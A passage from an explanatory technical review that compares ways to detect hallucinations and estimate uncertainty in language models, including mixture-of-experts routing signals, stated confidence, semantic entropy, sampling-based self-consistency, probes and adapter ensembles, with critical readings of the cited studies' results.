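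The model adds y to the token's internal state, which goes on to the next layer. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. Their probabilities are 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03. If k is 2, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Real layers have more experts. OLMoE, a small open research model, picks 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 picks 8 of 128 in each of 30 layers and also runs one shared expert on every token. The computation needed to process a token depends on k, not N, so developers can add experts without making the model much slower.

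### Why experts are not an ensemble

Each member of an ensemble learns to answer the question by itself, so two members can give different answers. An expert outputs a list of internal numbers rather than an answer, and the model converts its internal state into word probabilities only after the last layer. The standard entropy decomposition requires each member's probabilities for the same set of answers, so researchers cannot apply it to experts.

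Training also doesn't push experts toward similar outputs. The loss depends only on the whole model's output, so the experts learn to be useful in combination. Suppose the right change to a token's state is (2, 2), and two experts, each weighted 0.5, output (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their weighted sum is correct. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. It is 0 for these two outputs, so an overseer who treated low similarity as disagreement would flag a layer whose output was correct.

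Experts also learn from different tokens, because the router decides which tokens each one sees in training. If one expert handles mostly numbers and another mostly legal terms, running the legal expert on a number does not provide a useful second opinion. Similar outputs don't show that the model is right either, because all the experts learn from the same text under the same loss. If the model has learned a false rule about flood insurance, the experts the router chooses may all contribute to it.

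Router entropy, the entropy of the probabilities in step 2, is just as ambiguous. In the four-expert example it is 1.05 nats out of a maximum of 1.39. A high value may mean that no expert suits the token, which could indicate an unfamiliar input, or that several experts would do equally well. Developers also commonly add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly across experts, which changes the router's probabilities for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. These signals may still predict errors, but this has to be tested by measurement because the analogy with ensembles does not support it.

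### Signals read from OLMoE and Gemma 4

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, read such signals from OLMoE and Gemma 4 without changing either model. Both models answered questions about news from 2024 and 2025, once with a supporting passage in the prompt and once without. Another language model, GLM-5.1, compared each answer with the reference evidence and labelled it hallucinated if it contained unsupported content. The team trained a detector, InnerExpert, on these answers and tested it on news questions from the first half of 2026 and on 200 questions from each of four other collections. The table gives the average AUROC over the five test sets for telling hallucinated answers from supported ones.

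| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Evenness of expert use (entropy) | 0.613 | 0.884 |
| Hidden-state score (no expert signals) | 0.817 | 0.722 |
| HaluNet, a trained detector (no expert signals) | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, trained on all signals | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Expert similarity is the closest of these to ensemble disagreement. It combines the cosines between the chosen experts' outputs, weighting each pair by the router's probabilities. Its relationship to hallucination was reversed between Gemma and OLMoE, but which model had which relationship is unclear. Fonseca and colleagues expected low similarity to indicate trouble, but they do not say whether they reversed the score before computing the AUROC. If they did, hallucinated answers had less similar experts on Gemma, as the ensemble analogy predicts,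 and more similar experts on OLMoE. If they did not, hallucinated answers had more similar experts on Gemma and less similar experts on OLMoE.

The direction of the router entropy signal also differs between models. It was expected to be higher for hallucinated answers, and on OLMoE it was, though only slightly. On Gemma, the result of 0.327 means that hallucinated answers usually had lower router entropy. Reversing the score would give 0.673, which is moderately useful, but an overseer would know to reverse it only after checking a sample of that model's answers.

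The similarity formula also compares each expert with itself. As written, it is Σ_i Σ_j g_i g_j cos(e_i, e_j), where e_i is the output of expert i and the sums run over all the chosen experts, so it includes self-pairs, whose cosine is always 1. Suppose eight experts have equal weights and any two different ones have a cosine of 0.05. The 8 self-pairs contribute 8 units and the 56 other pairs contribute 2.8, so about three quarters of the score comes from comparing experts with themselves. The weights are also not rescaled, so the score rises when the router concentrates its probability on the chosen experts. The score may therefore depend more on how concentrated the router's probabilities were than on whether the experts agreed.

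### What the trained detector may have learned

InnerExpert feeds all these signals to a classifier that scores each token, and the highest token score is the answer's score. The classifier receives 1,360 numbers per token from OLMoE and 4,470 from Gemma. Most of these numbers are each expert's share of the routing weight so far in the answer. HaluNet instead uses token probabilities and the model's hidden states. Fonseca and colleagues rebuilt HaluNet from its published description because no code was available.

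InnerExpert leads HaluNet by 0.031 on OLMoE and 0.011 on Gemma, but this lead can't be credited to the expert signals. InnerExpert also uses attention and hidden-state scores that any language model could supply, and it uses a different kind of classifier. The figures in the table come from a version that uses decision trees. Changing only the type of classifier moved the OLMoE result between 0.610 and 0.882, a far larger range than the lead over HaluNet. The paper does not include the obvious test, which is to train the same classifier without the expert signals.

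The presence of evidence explains much of what there was to detect. Here are the labels for the news questions used in training:

| | Hallucinated without evidence | Hallucinated with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 99.7% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 85.4% | 13.3% |

A detector that simply flagged every answer written without a supporting passage in the prompt would catch 87% of the hallucinated answers on Gemma and pass 86% of the supported ones. The AUROC of a yes/no score is the average of those two shares, so this detector would reach 0.86 on Gemma, and 0.80 on OLMoE. On the 2026 news questions, which had the same design, InnerExpert scored 0.938 on Gemma and 0.928 on OLMoE. It probably learned more than whether evidence was present, but much less than those scores suggest. The other test sets also seem to mix the two conditions. The paper's counts show equal numbers of answers with and without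 evidence in all of them, although its main text says that three had no evidence.

The insurer already knows whether the policy text was in the prompt. Its staff would want to know which replies are wrong even when the prompt includes it, but the paper does not report a separate AUROC for answers given with evidence.

Answer length, which the study does not control for, could account for some of the rest. With evidence, Gemma often replied in a few words, such as "19%" or "Luke Humphries", but without it, Gemma tended to write a sentence or two. The measures of expert use accumulate over the answer. After one token, at most eight routed experts per layer have been active, but after fifty, many more have. A longer answer therefore tends to look more evenly spread across experts whether or not it is true, which may be why this signal alone reached 0.884 on Gemma. Taking the highest token score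 also gives longer answers more chances to trigger a warning.

### What the labels measured

The judge's labels record whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is correct. One question asked who had won an award for best director, and the supporting passage said only that the director of "Barbie" had won it. Gemma correctly answered "Greta Gerwig", but the judge labelled this a hallucination because the passage did not name her. A strict standard of support might suit the insurer, whose replies should follow from the policy. But a detector trained on such labels will also send some correct answers for review.

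To validate the labels, one person assessed 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 86.5% of them. The person accepted 20 of the 100 answers that the judge had called hallucinated and rejected 7 of the 100 that it had passed. The judge had disagreed with a cruder automatic method on half of the sample, so the sample was probably harder than usual, and agreement on typical answers may be higher. All 200 answers came from the news questions used in training, and the person judged whole answers, not the individual words that the judge had marked.

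This matters because scoring single tokens is InnerExpert's most distinctive ability. The decision-tree version had a token-level AUROC of 0.736 on OLMoE and 0.753 on Gemma, compared with 0.639 and 0.551 for the best single signal that did not use experts. A reviewer could use these scores to find the doubtful figure in a long reply. However, tokens from answers without evidence are far more likely to be labeled hallucinated, so these results may also partly reflect whether the answer had evidence.

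On OLMoE, three of the test sets contained only 19 to 22 supported answers out of 400, so a few answers could change the AUROC noticeably. On the 2026 news questions, which had 95 supported answers, HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.928 for InnerExpert.

InnerExpert needs only one pass, but extracting and classifying the signals raised the time to generate 100 tokens from 1.1 to 3.5 seconds on OLMoE and from 3.8 to 9.4 seconds on Gemma. HaluNet increased generation time by about a tenth. Drawing five extra answers to compare took longer still, at 6 to 7 seconds on OLMoE and 19 to 24 seconds on Gemma.

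The decision threshold also transferred badly. Fonseca and colleagues chose it using the F1 score on the training questions. F1 is high only when a detector finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. With the decision-tree version on Gemma, F1 for whole answers was 0.80 on the 2026 news questions but only 0.41 on another collection, where the AUROC was still 0.865. An office that checked only the replies above that threshold might miss most of the errors.

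### A router that holds a distribution over its choices

Li and Wicker retrain part of the model so that its router can express uncertainty. The largest set of their experiments uses Granite, a model from IBM with 3 billion parameters and 32 layers, each of which picks 8 of 40 experts. In ten of the layers they add a small network that reads the token's state and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the router's scores. A draw from it is

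l = l_original + Δμ + Lε,

where Δμ is a predicted shift in each score and ε is random noise with a variance of one. The matrix L controls how much the scores vary and which of them vary together, so that two experts suited to similar tokens can rise and fall as a pair. The covariance matrix is Σ = LLᵀ.

For each token, the router takes 35 draws, applies a softmax to each, averages the resulting probabilities and then picks the top eight experts. Picking experts separately for each draw could activate many more of them and lose the efficiency of the design. Because the router picks one set of experts, the learned uncertainty is about which experts to use, and the model still produces one answer, with no ensemble members that could disagree about it.

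The added networks learn from the usual task loss plus a penalty proportional to

½ (tr Σ + ‖Δμ‖² − N − log |Σ|),

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances. This penalty is zero when the shifts are zero and every score varies independently with a variance of one. It pulls the router towards a level of noise that the researchers chose, and the training data pull it away where noise hurts performance. The size of the variance therefore depends partly on that choice, as the size of the disagreement did in Young's linear example.

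Li and Wicker chose the ten layers in which random noise most often changed the selected experts. For this choice, they set the noise's standard deviation in each dimension to 0.01 times the length of the whole vector. Granite's vectors have 1,536 dimensions, so the noise was about 39% as long as the vector, though they call it minute. In the standard model, it left roughly five of the eight experts unchanged. At a tenth of that level, nearly all of them stayed the same, so the standard router is less fragile than their description suggests.

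Here are the results on OpenBookQA, the set of elementary science questions used in the adapter experiments:

| Router in Granite | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 0.252 | 1.38 |
| Fixed routing temperature | 71.6% | 0.107 | 0.77 |
| Dropout in the router | 73.4% | 0.037 | 0.65 |
| Learned distribution | 74.0% | 0.015 | 0.65 |

The learned distribution nearly eliminates the calibration error, but dropout in the router achieves about 90% of that reduction and the same log loss. Both sets of probabilities carry some information about individual questions. For comparison, a model with 74% accuracy that gave every chosen answer a confidence of 74% and split the rest evenly over the other three options would have a log loss of 0.86.

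The paper's "Temp-Scale" method applies a fixed temperature to the router's scores and then picks experts at random according to the resulting probabilities. This changes the answers, which is why accuracy fell. Ordinary temperature scaling instead rescales the model's final outputs by a single number. It leaves the chosen answers unchanged and often works well on familiar questions like these. Li and Wicker did not test it, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 0.252 to 0.015 it could have achieved without changing the router.

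ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.127 to 0.014 for Qwen and from 0.168 to 0.054 for DeepSeek, the other two models tested, again with little change in accuracy. On medical exam questions, the learned distribution reduced Granite's ECE from 0.183 to 0.022, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. An insurer would not want better-calibrated answers if it meant five or six more errors in every hundred.

### Detecting a new dataset

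Li and Wicker also used the total variance of the router's scores, tr Σ, to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. They trained Granite on OpenBookQA, then mixed OpenBookQA questions with questions from another dataset. They measured how well each signal separated the two by AUROC, which here is the chance that a question from the other dataset gets a higher uncertainty score than one from OpenBookQA.

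| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router entropy, standard router | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Score variance, dropout in the router | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Score variance, learned distribution | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |

Most of the gain comes from medicine and law, which are easy to recognise as new subjects. ARC-Easy, another collection of school science questions, showed no gain. The insurer would easily notice that customers had started to ask about medicine, but it would need more help noticing a small change, such as questions about familiar policies that now involve an unusual kind of damage.

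These figures also do not measure whether the answers were right. The reported detection results do not include how well the variance ranks errors within a dataset, or how accurate the model was on the unfamiliar datasets. The datasets may also differ in style, length and subject, and the router could respond to any of these.

Router entropy was also a weak baseline. In his thesis, Li also measured the entropy of the model's final word probabilities, which needs no access to the router. For separating medical questions from OpenBookQA, this output entropy had an AUROC of 0.762 on the unmodified model, compared with 0.679 for router entropy. With the learned distribution in place, the AUROC of output entropy rose to 0.853, slightly better than the 0.844 for the router's variance. Retraining the router therefore helped, but an overseer could get the benefit from the model's output alone.

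In another version of the method, the router learns a temperature for each token, which is meant to be higher when the token is ambiguous to the router. On Granite, this temperature had an average AUROC of 0.509, about the same as guessing. Li attributes the failure to training, in which the ordinary task loss outweighed the term meant to keep the temperature informative. A quantity designed to represent uncertainty may not do so after training.

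### Uncertainty in the experts' own weights

Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, treat the experts' weights as uncertain and leave the router unchanged. After fine-tuning, they apply a Laplace approximation to the second of each expert's two layers, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, as Laplace-LoRA does for adapters. Each draw from this Gaussian gives a slightly different version of the whole model, and the method averages the versions' answer probabilities. Unlike the experts within one layer, these versions all answer the same question, so they form an internal ensemble.

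An expert in a large model has tens of millions of weights in that layer, far too many to store how every pair varies together. Dialameh and colleagues compress this information into a matrix of about 100 by 100 numbers for each expert. They also assume that the weights of different experts vary independently, although this is probably false for experts that often process the same tokens.

They fine-tuned Qwen and DeepSeek on OpenBookQA and tested them on other question sets. The table gives ECE on two of these.

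| Method | Qwen, ARC-Challenge | Qwen, MMLU | DeepSeek, ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fine-tuned model | 0.298 | 0.134 | 0.242 | 0.104 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.284 | 0.137 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
| Ensemble of fine-tuned models | 0.210 | 0.130 | 0.172 | 0.101 |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | 0.090 | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.139 |
| Laplace approximation on experts | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 0.118 |

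On ARC-Challenge, the new method reduced calibration error by about three quarters for Qwen and 65% for DeepSeek, while the ensemble of separately fine-tuned models reduced it by less than a third for both. Applying the same approximation to adapters instead of experts gives most of the improvement, so there is little reason to think experts are a special source of information about uncertainty. On MMLU the gains were small, and for DeepSeek the method was worse than the single model, contrary to the paper's claim that it had the lowest expected calibration error on every test.

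The results under shift also look odd. For Qwen, every method's ECE is only slightly lower under shift than in a separate experiment where Dialameh and colleagues fine-tuned and tested the models on the same question set, and all 90 margins of error in the shift table are identical to those in the other. Training only on elementary science should have changed the results considerably, and independent experiments would not normally match this closely, so the shift results need replication before anyone relies on them. The paper also lists temperature scaling as a baseline but gives no results for it.

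The two attempts to add uncertainty gave different results about where in the model it is most useful. When Dialameh and colleagues left a quarter of the layers untreated, calibration was worst if those were the first quarter. Qwen's ECE on OpenBookQA was 0.135 with the first quarter untreated and 0.066 with the last quarter untreated. Li and Wicker found that treating only the first ten layers of Granite barely helped, with an ECE of 0.242, while treating the last ten lowered it to 0.104. The methods change different parts of different models, so both results may be correct, but neither gives a general rule about which layers to monitor.

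### Reading a model and retraining it

Of the measurements discussed here, only those on unmodified OLMoE and Gemma 4 address whether existing experts reveal errors. They show that a classifier can find information about unsupported answers in a model's internal signals. They don't show that this information comes from expert disagreement, because similarity and router entropy each had opposite relationships with unsupported answers in the two models. An overseer using either measure would need checked answers from each model to learn how to interpret it.

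The retrained router and the uncertain expert weights both add uncertainty to a model, which often makes its probabilities more accurate, at least on multiple-choice questions. Methods that take less compute, including ordinary temperature scaling, might do as well. Neither the router method nor the expert-weight method compares the experts' outputs with one another, so their better calibration is not evidence that disagreement among experts signals uncertainty.

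An insurer that rents a model through an online service usually cannot see the router. One that runs an open model could test whether the router's signals rank errors better than the entropy of the model's word probabilities does, using a few hundred checked replies of similar length, all written with the policy text in the prompt. If they do not, there is no reason to run the slower pass.

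## How stated confidence and repeated sampling compare

Stated confidence and repeated sampling require only the model's text, so an overseer can use them without access to the model's internals. An internal ensemble must outperform both to justify the effort of building it.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest method is to prompt the model for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compare this with several variants. In one, the model gives several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with confidences that sum to 100%. Asked how long a customer has to report a claim, the model might put 62% on "30 days", 25% on "60 days" and 13% on "none of the above". Another variant uses a fixed list to convert ordinary phrases, such as "I am not very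 sure", into numbers.

A probability-of-truth prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The overseer reads the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". This method, introduced by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), avoids the distortion in the percentages that models state, but it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a longer version whose prompt includes worked examples. Each example has a question, the model's answer, several other sampled answers and a score for correctness. The model can learn from these examples that an answer is often wrong when the samples vary widely. This version therefore needs repeated sampling and some checked answers.

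Developers can also train a model to report its confidence. Rewarding only correct answers gives the model no incentive to report its confidence accurately, but a penalty called the Brier score does. If the model states confidence c, the penalty is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. For a model that is right with probability p, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest when c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60% and 0.33 if it states 90%. This training requires questions with known answers and access to the model's weights. In the recent results below, researchers prompted models for their confidence without retraining them to report it.

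### Comparing repeated answers

Self-consistency is the share of sampled replies that give the same answer. Suppose the model answers the question about reporting a claim ten times. Seven replies say 30 days, two say 60 days and one says 90 days, so "30 days" has a self-consistency of 0.7. Semantic entropy also takes into account how the other replies divide:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

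If the three minority replies had all said 60 days, self-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would fall to 0.61. With ten replies, entropy ranges from 0 when they all match to 2.30 when they all differ.

The difficult step is deciding which replies match. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024, uses a separate language model to judge whether one reply implies another, and groups two replies together only if each implies the other. "You are covered up to £5,000" implies "You are covered", but not the reverse, so they go in different groups. The procedure takes each reply in turn and adds it to a matching group, or starts a new group if none matches. According to Kossen and colleagues, it typically needs 5 to 10 replies per question, which multiplies the compute needed to answer by the same factor.

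Grouping works less well as replies get longer, because longer replies are more likely to differ in some detail. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found a rank correlation of 0.83 between average reply length and the number of groups. If all ten replies land in separate groups, the entropy is 2.30 whether they nearly agree or have nothing in common. Nguyen and colleagues instead score the similarity of every pair of replies. This ranked errors better on five question-answering datasets, though the replies from the two models they tested averaged only four or five words. They did not test replies of several sentences, like those the insurer sends its customers.

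### How well they rank errors

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The table shows AUROC averaged over three sets of 500 questions with free-text answers: trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and questions about a passage. "Candidates" is the prompt that asks the model to spread 100% over several answers.

| Model | Single percentage, one pass | Candidates, one pass | Semantic entropy, five samples | Candidates, five passes |
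|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.728 | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.665 | 0.750 | 0.779 | 0.829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.766 | 0.817 | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| Average | 0.722 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.825 |

On average, one pass with the candidates prompt did slightly better than semantic entropy with five samples, but only because of GPT-5-mini. Semantic entropy did better on the other three models, and running the candidates prompt five times and averaging the confidences of replies with the same meaning did better still. An overseer who is already paying for five samples should therefore ask for a confidence with each one, since the extra text costs little.

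Stated percentages were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.235, compared with 0.141 for one pass of the candidates prompt and 0.086 for five passes. Qwen3-4B's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.643 on the questions that required combining facts, of which it answered 26% correctly. GPT-5-mini's had an ECE of 0.010 on questions about a passage, of which it answered 96% correctly. A model that claimed 90% to 95% confidence in every answer would produce roughly both figures, so low ECE on an easy test is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence tracks whether its answers are correct.

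Sampling takes more compute with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested three open models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple choice, and each sample could run to 60,000 tokens. Here is the AUROC of stated confidence, self-consistency and a simple average of the two.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities | Law only |
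|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 | 0.594 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 | 0.668 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 | 0.654 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 | 0.681 |

In all three broad subject areas, combining stated confidence with agreement between two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement sorts the questions into two groups. When the samples disagree, at most one is right, and the study picks between them at random, so the chosen answer is right no more than half the time. Stated confidence then ranks the questions within each group. Having a second pass read and judge the working helped far less than drawing a second sample.

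The methods did worst in law, which is probably the closest of these subjects to the insurer's work. A single stated confidence was only a little better than guessing. Self-consistency did better, but even the average of both signals over eight samples reached only 0.681.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a much larger advantage for sampling in nine other reasoning models. They drew 100 extra samples for each question and measured how many matched the original answer. Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, this gave an AUROC of 0.836 and an ECE of 0.090, compared with 0.635 and 0.268 for stated confidence, even with the best of ten prompts. The number of samples probably explains part of the difference between the studies, because self-consistency was still improving at eight samples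 in the earlier one. The models were also different, and more of the questions had free-text answers.

Zollo and colleagues' results also conflict with Tian and colleagues' 2023 argument that, for models trained on human feedback, stated confidence is often better than token probabilities. In the newer tests, the average token probability of the whole response did slightly better than stated confidence on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.655 and an ECE of 0.197.

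Small tests can produce unreliable rankings. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared detectors on 200 trivia questions. On Llama-3.2-3B, a crude comparison of word sequences scored 0.836 and semantic entropy 0.691, while on Qwen2.5-3B semantic entropy came first with 0.892. But Llama answered only 12 questions correctly and Qwen only 5, and the confidence intervals overlapped too much for either ranking to be reliable.

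### Calibration over meanings and what later training does to it

The share of replies in the largest group can also serve as the probability that the group's answer is right. If it is calibrated, among questions where 70% of replies have the same meaning, that answer is right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, with 50 replies per question, in more than 650 experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Small models did about as well as large ones, and none had been trained for this kind of calibration.

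Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration over meanings through the pretraining loss. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on replies with one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making those replies a little less likely whenever their total probability is 70%. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Pretraining should already have made the adjustments that are easy to learn, though this claim rests on weaker proofs and on experiments.

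The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict, before writing its first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. It does not need to know which meaning is correct. To test this, the researchers trained small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Where an adapter predicted this distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

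The explanation implies that step-by-step reasoning can make a model poorly calibrated, because the model cannot predict its answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. Their most common answer was nearly always right, but many individual replies disagreed with it.

Post-training can also make calibration worse, because a model can earn rewards for preferred or correct answers without giving accurate probabilities. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between replies. Across many model families, versions trained as assistants were often overconfident.

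Fine-tuning such an assistant on the insurer's approved replies would use the ordinary loss again but might not restore calibration. The theory concerns loss on the test questions, and the adapters that Wang and colleagues trained repeatedly on about 400 questions had very high loss on new ones. The theory also applies only to questions like those in training, so it does not guarantee calibration after a distribution shift.

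### Learning a correction from pairs of replies

Drawing 100 samples per question is impractical for most offices. Zollo and colleagues try to learn in advance, from a few samples per question, what drawing many would have shown. Suppose the insurer has 400 old questions with no checked answers. It draws two replies to each, records the average token probability of the first, and notes whether the second agrees with it. If the replies agree on 65% of the questions with a token probability near 0.9, then a new reply with that token probability gets a confidence of 65%. The correction is a step function fitted to all the questions, and it never falls as the token probability rises. After that, each new question needs only one reply.

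A single pair of replies is weak evidence about one question, because the two either agree or do not. But across many questions with similar scores, the agreement rate estimates their average self-consistency. The team also tried training a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state, then correcting the classifier's score in the same way.

On new questions from the same dataset, correcting token probabilities reduced ECE from 0.197 to 0.069. AUROC barely changed, as expected from a correction that only rescales the scores. The learned version had an ECE of about 0.08. Its AUROC was 0.708 when the classifier trained on five replies per question, still far below the 0.836 from sampling each new question 100 times.

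Zollo and colleagues then learned the correction on one set of questions and tested it on another. They used mathematics problems in eight languages, dividing the languages into groups and training on one group at a time. They also transferred corrections between two mathematics datasets and among three question-answering datasets. The table gives ECE.

| Method | New languages | New mathematics dataset | New question-answering dataset |
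|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Corrected token probability | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned version, two replies | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Self-consistency, 100 samples | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

Under language shift, the learned version had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. It kept about three quarters of its unshifted improvement on new question-answering datasets, but almost none on new mathematics datasets. There, its ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095, close to the 0.101 of raw token probabilities, and correcting token probabilities directly made them worse.

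The shift in this experiment affected only the two corrections. The other methods used no calibration questions, so their results are their ordinary performance on the test data. Self-consistency had almost the same ECE on mathematics with and without the shift, 0.035 and 0.037. This is an argument for methods that don't need calibration data, but it does not show that sampling stays reliable on material unlike the model's training data.

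### The same wrong answer every time

The corrections learned from pairs are trained to match agreement rather than correctness. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, they will learn to assign it high confidence. Semantic entropy has the same weakness, since ten replies that all give 60 days score zero even if the correct answer under the policy is 30.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) sampled several replies to each question and picked out the questions on which every reply had the same meaning. In some datasets, nearly half of these unanimous answers were wrong. Readers can also estimate the error rate for each combination of model and dataset, because one of the reported measures equals the share of correct answers when the score being tested never varies.

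| Model | Chinese questions (CSQA) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% wrong | 25% wrong |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% wrong | 14% wrong |

An office that sent every unanimous reply unchecked would send all these errors. The insurer's rate might be lower if its model has the policy text in the prompt, since these questions test what a model remembers. But semantic entropy cannot rank the unanimous answers, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5.

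Ma and colleagues try to recover a signal from the scores that the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 12 and 9 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 5 and 2. Yet higher scores may mean that the model was trained on more data of that kind. Their measure averages the raw scores over the replies. On unanimous answers, its AUROC was between 0.589 and 0.667, and over all questions it beat semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.06. This helps a little, but most of the difficulty remains, and the method needs access to the raw scores.

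Stated confidence can also vary when the answers do not. In the study of reasoning models, self-consistency over eight samples had an AUROC of only 0.597 for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while stated confidence averaged over the same samples reached 0.777. Very uniform answers may also explain why semantic entropy did badly on GPT-5-mini, though Wang and Zhang do not test this. Resampling cannot produce an alternative that the model never generates, which is one reason to use a different model as well.

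### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probes avoid most of the computation that sampling requires. To build one, they have the model answer a question once and save its internal state at a chosen layer. They then sample ten more replies, compute their semantic entropy and label it high or low. After repeating this for many questions, they fit a linear classifier to predict the label from the saved state. Training doesn't require correct answers to the questions. Once trained, the probe needs only one pass through the model, and it can use the state at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer.

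In their tests, these probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained directly on whether answers were correct, but they did not match full sampling. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives more recent AUROC figures for how well each signal detected wrong answers from Llama-3.2-3B.

| Signal | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
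| Probability of the reply | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| Full semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |

On TriviaQA, the probe kept only about a quarter of the advantage that full semantic entropy had over the reply's probability. On BioASQ it kept half. On MedicalQA, full semantic entropy did no better than the reply's probability. Most of these figures have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.06, so only the gap on TriviaQA is large enough to rely on.

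A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will also tend to miss confident repeated errors, since its training labels mark them as low uncertainty. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) adds a second probe that predicts how much a reply will hedge. Combining the two predictions improved detection for every model tested. Stated confidence and agreement also worked better together in reasoning models, but with these probes the overseer would not need to draw extra samples.

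### Adapter ensembles on the same questions

An ensemble can reveal errors that sampling from one model misses. Suppose one adapter always outputs "30 days" and another always outputs "60 days". Ten replies from either adapter alone have an entropy of zero, but five from each, pooled together, have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Finding out how often this matters would require testing both methods on the same questions with the same amount of computation, and few such tests exist.

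The closest evidence on adapter ensembles comes from Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They fine-tuned five adapters on each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To make the adapters differ, they varied adapter size, the parts of the model each adapter changed, the learning rate and the sample of training data.

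The method records the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives to each answer, rather than averaging the adapters' predictions. It commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative. If five adapters give "covered" probabilities of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.75 and 0.4, with the remaining probability on "not covered", the average for "covered" is 0.74. The method still does not commit, because the lowest probability for "covered" is 0.4 and the highest for "not covered" is 0.6. On a yes/no question, this rule commits only when every adapter favours the same answer, so it would still commit to an error that all five share.

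For written answers, the ensemble method keeps extending partial answers that no adapter's probabilities have ruled out, then groups the finished ones by meaning. Manchingal and colleagues compared it with Laplace-LoRA and with semantic entropy from 16 samples. When each method answered the same share of questions, the ensemble was more accurate than both on all three models, by up to 19 and 9.5 percentage points on CoQA and TriviaQA, with a supporting passage in the prompt.

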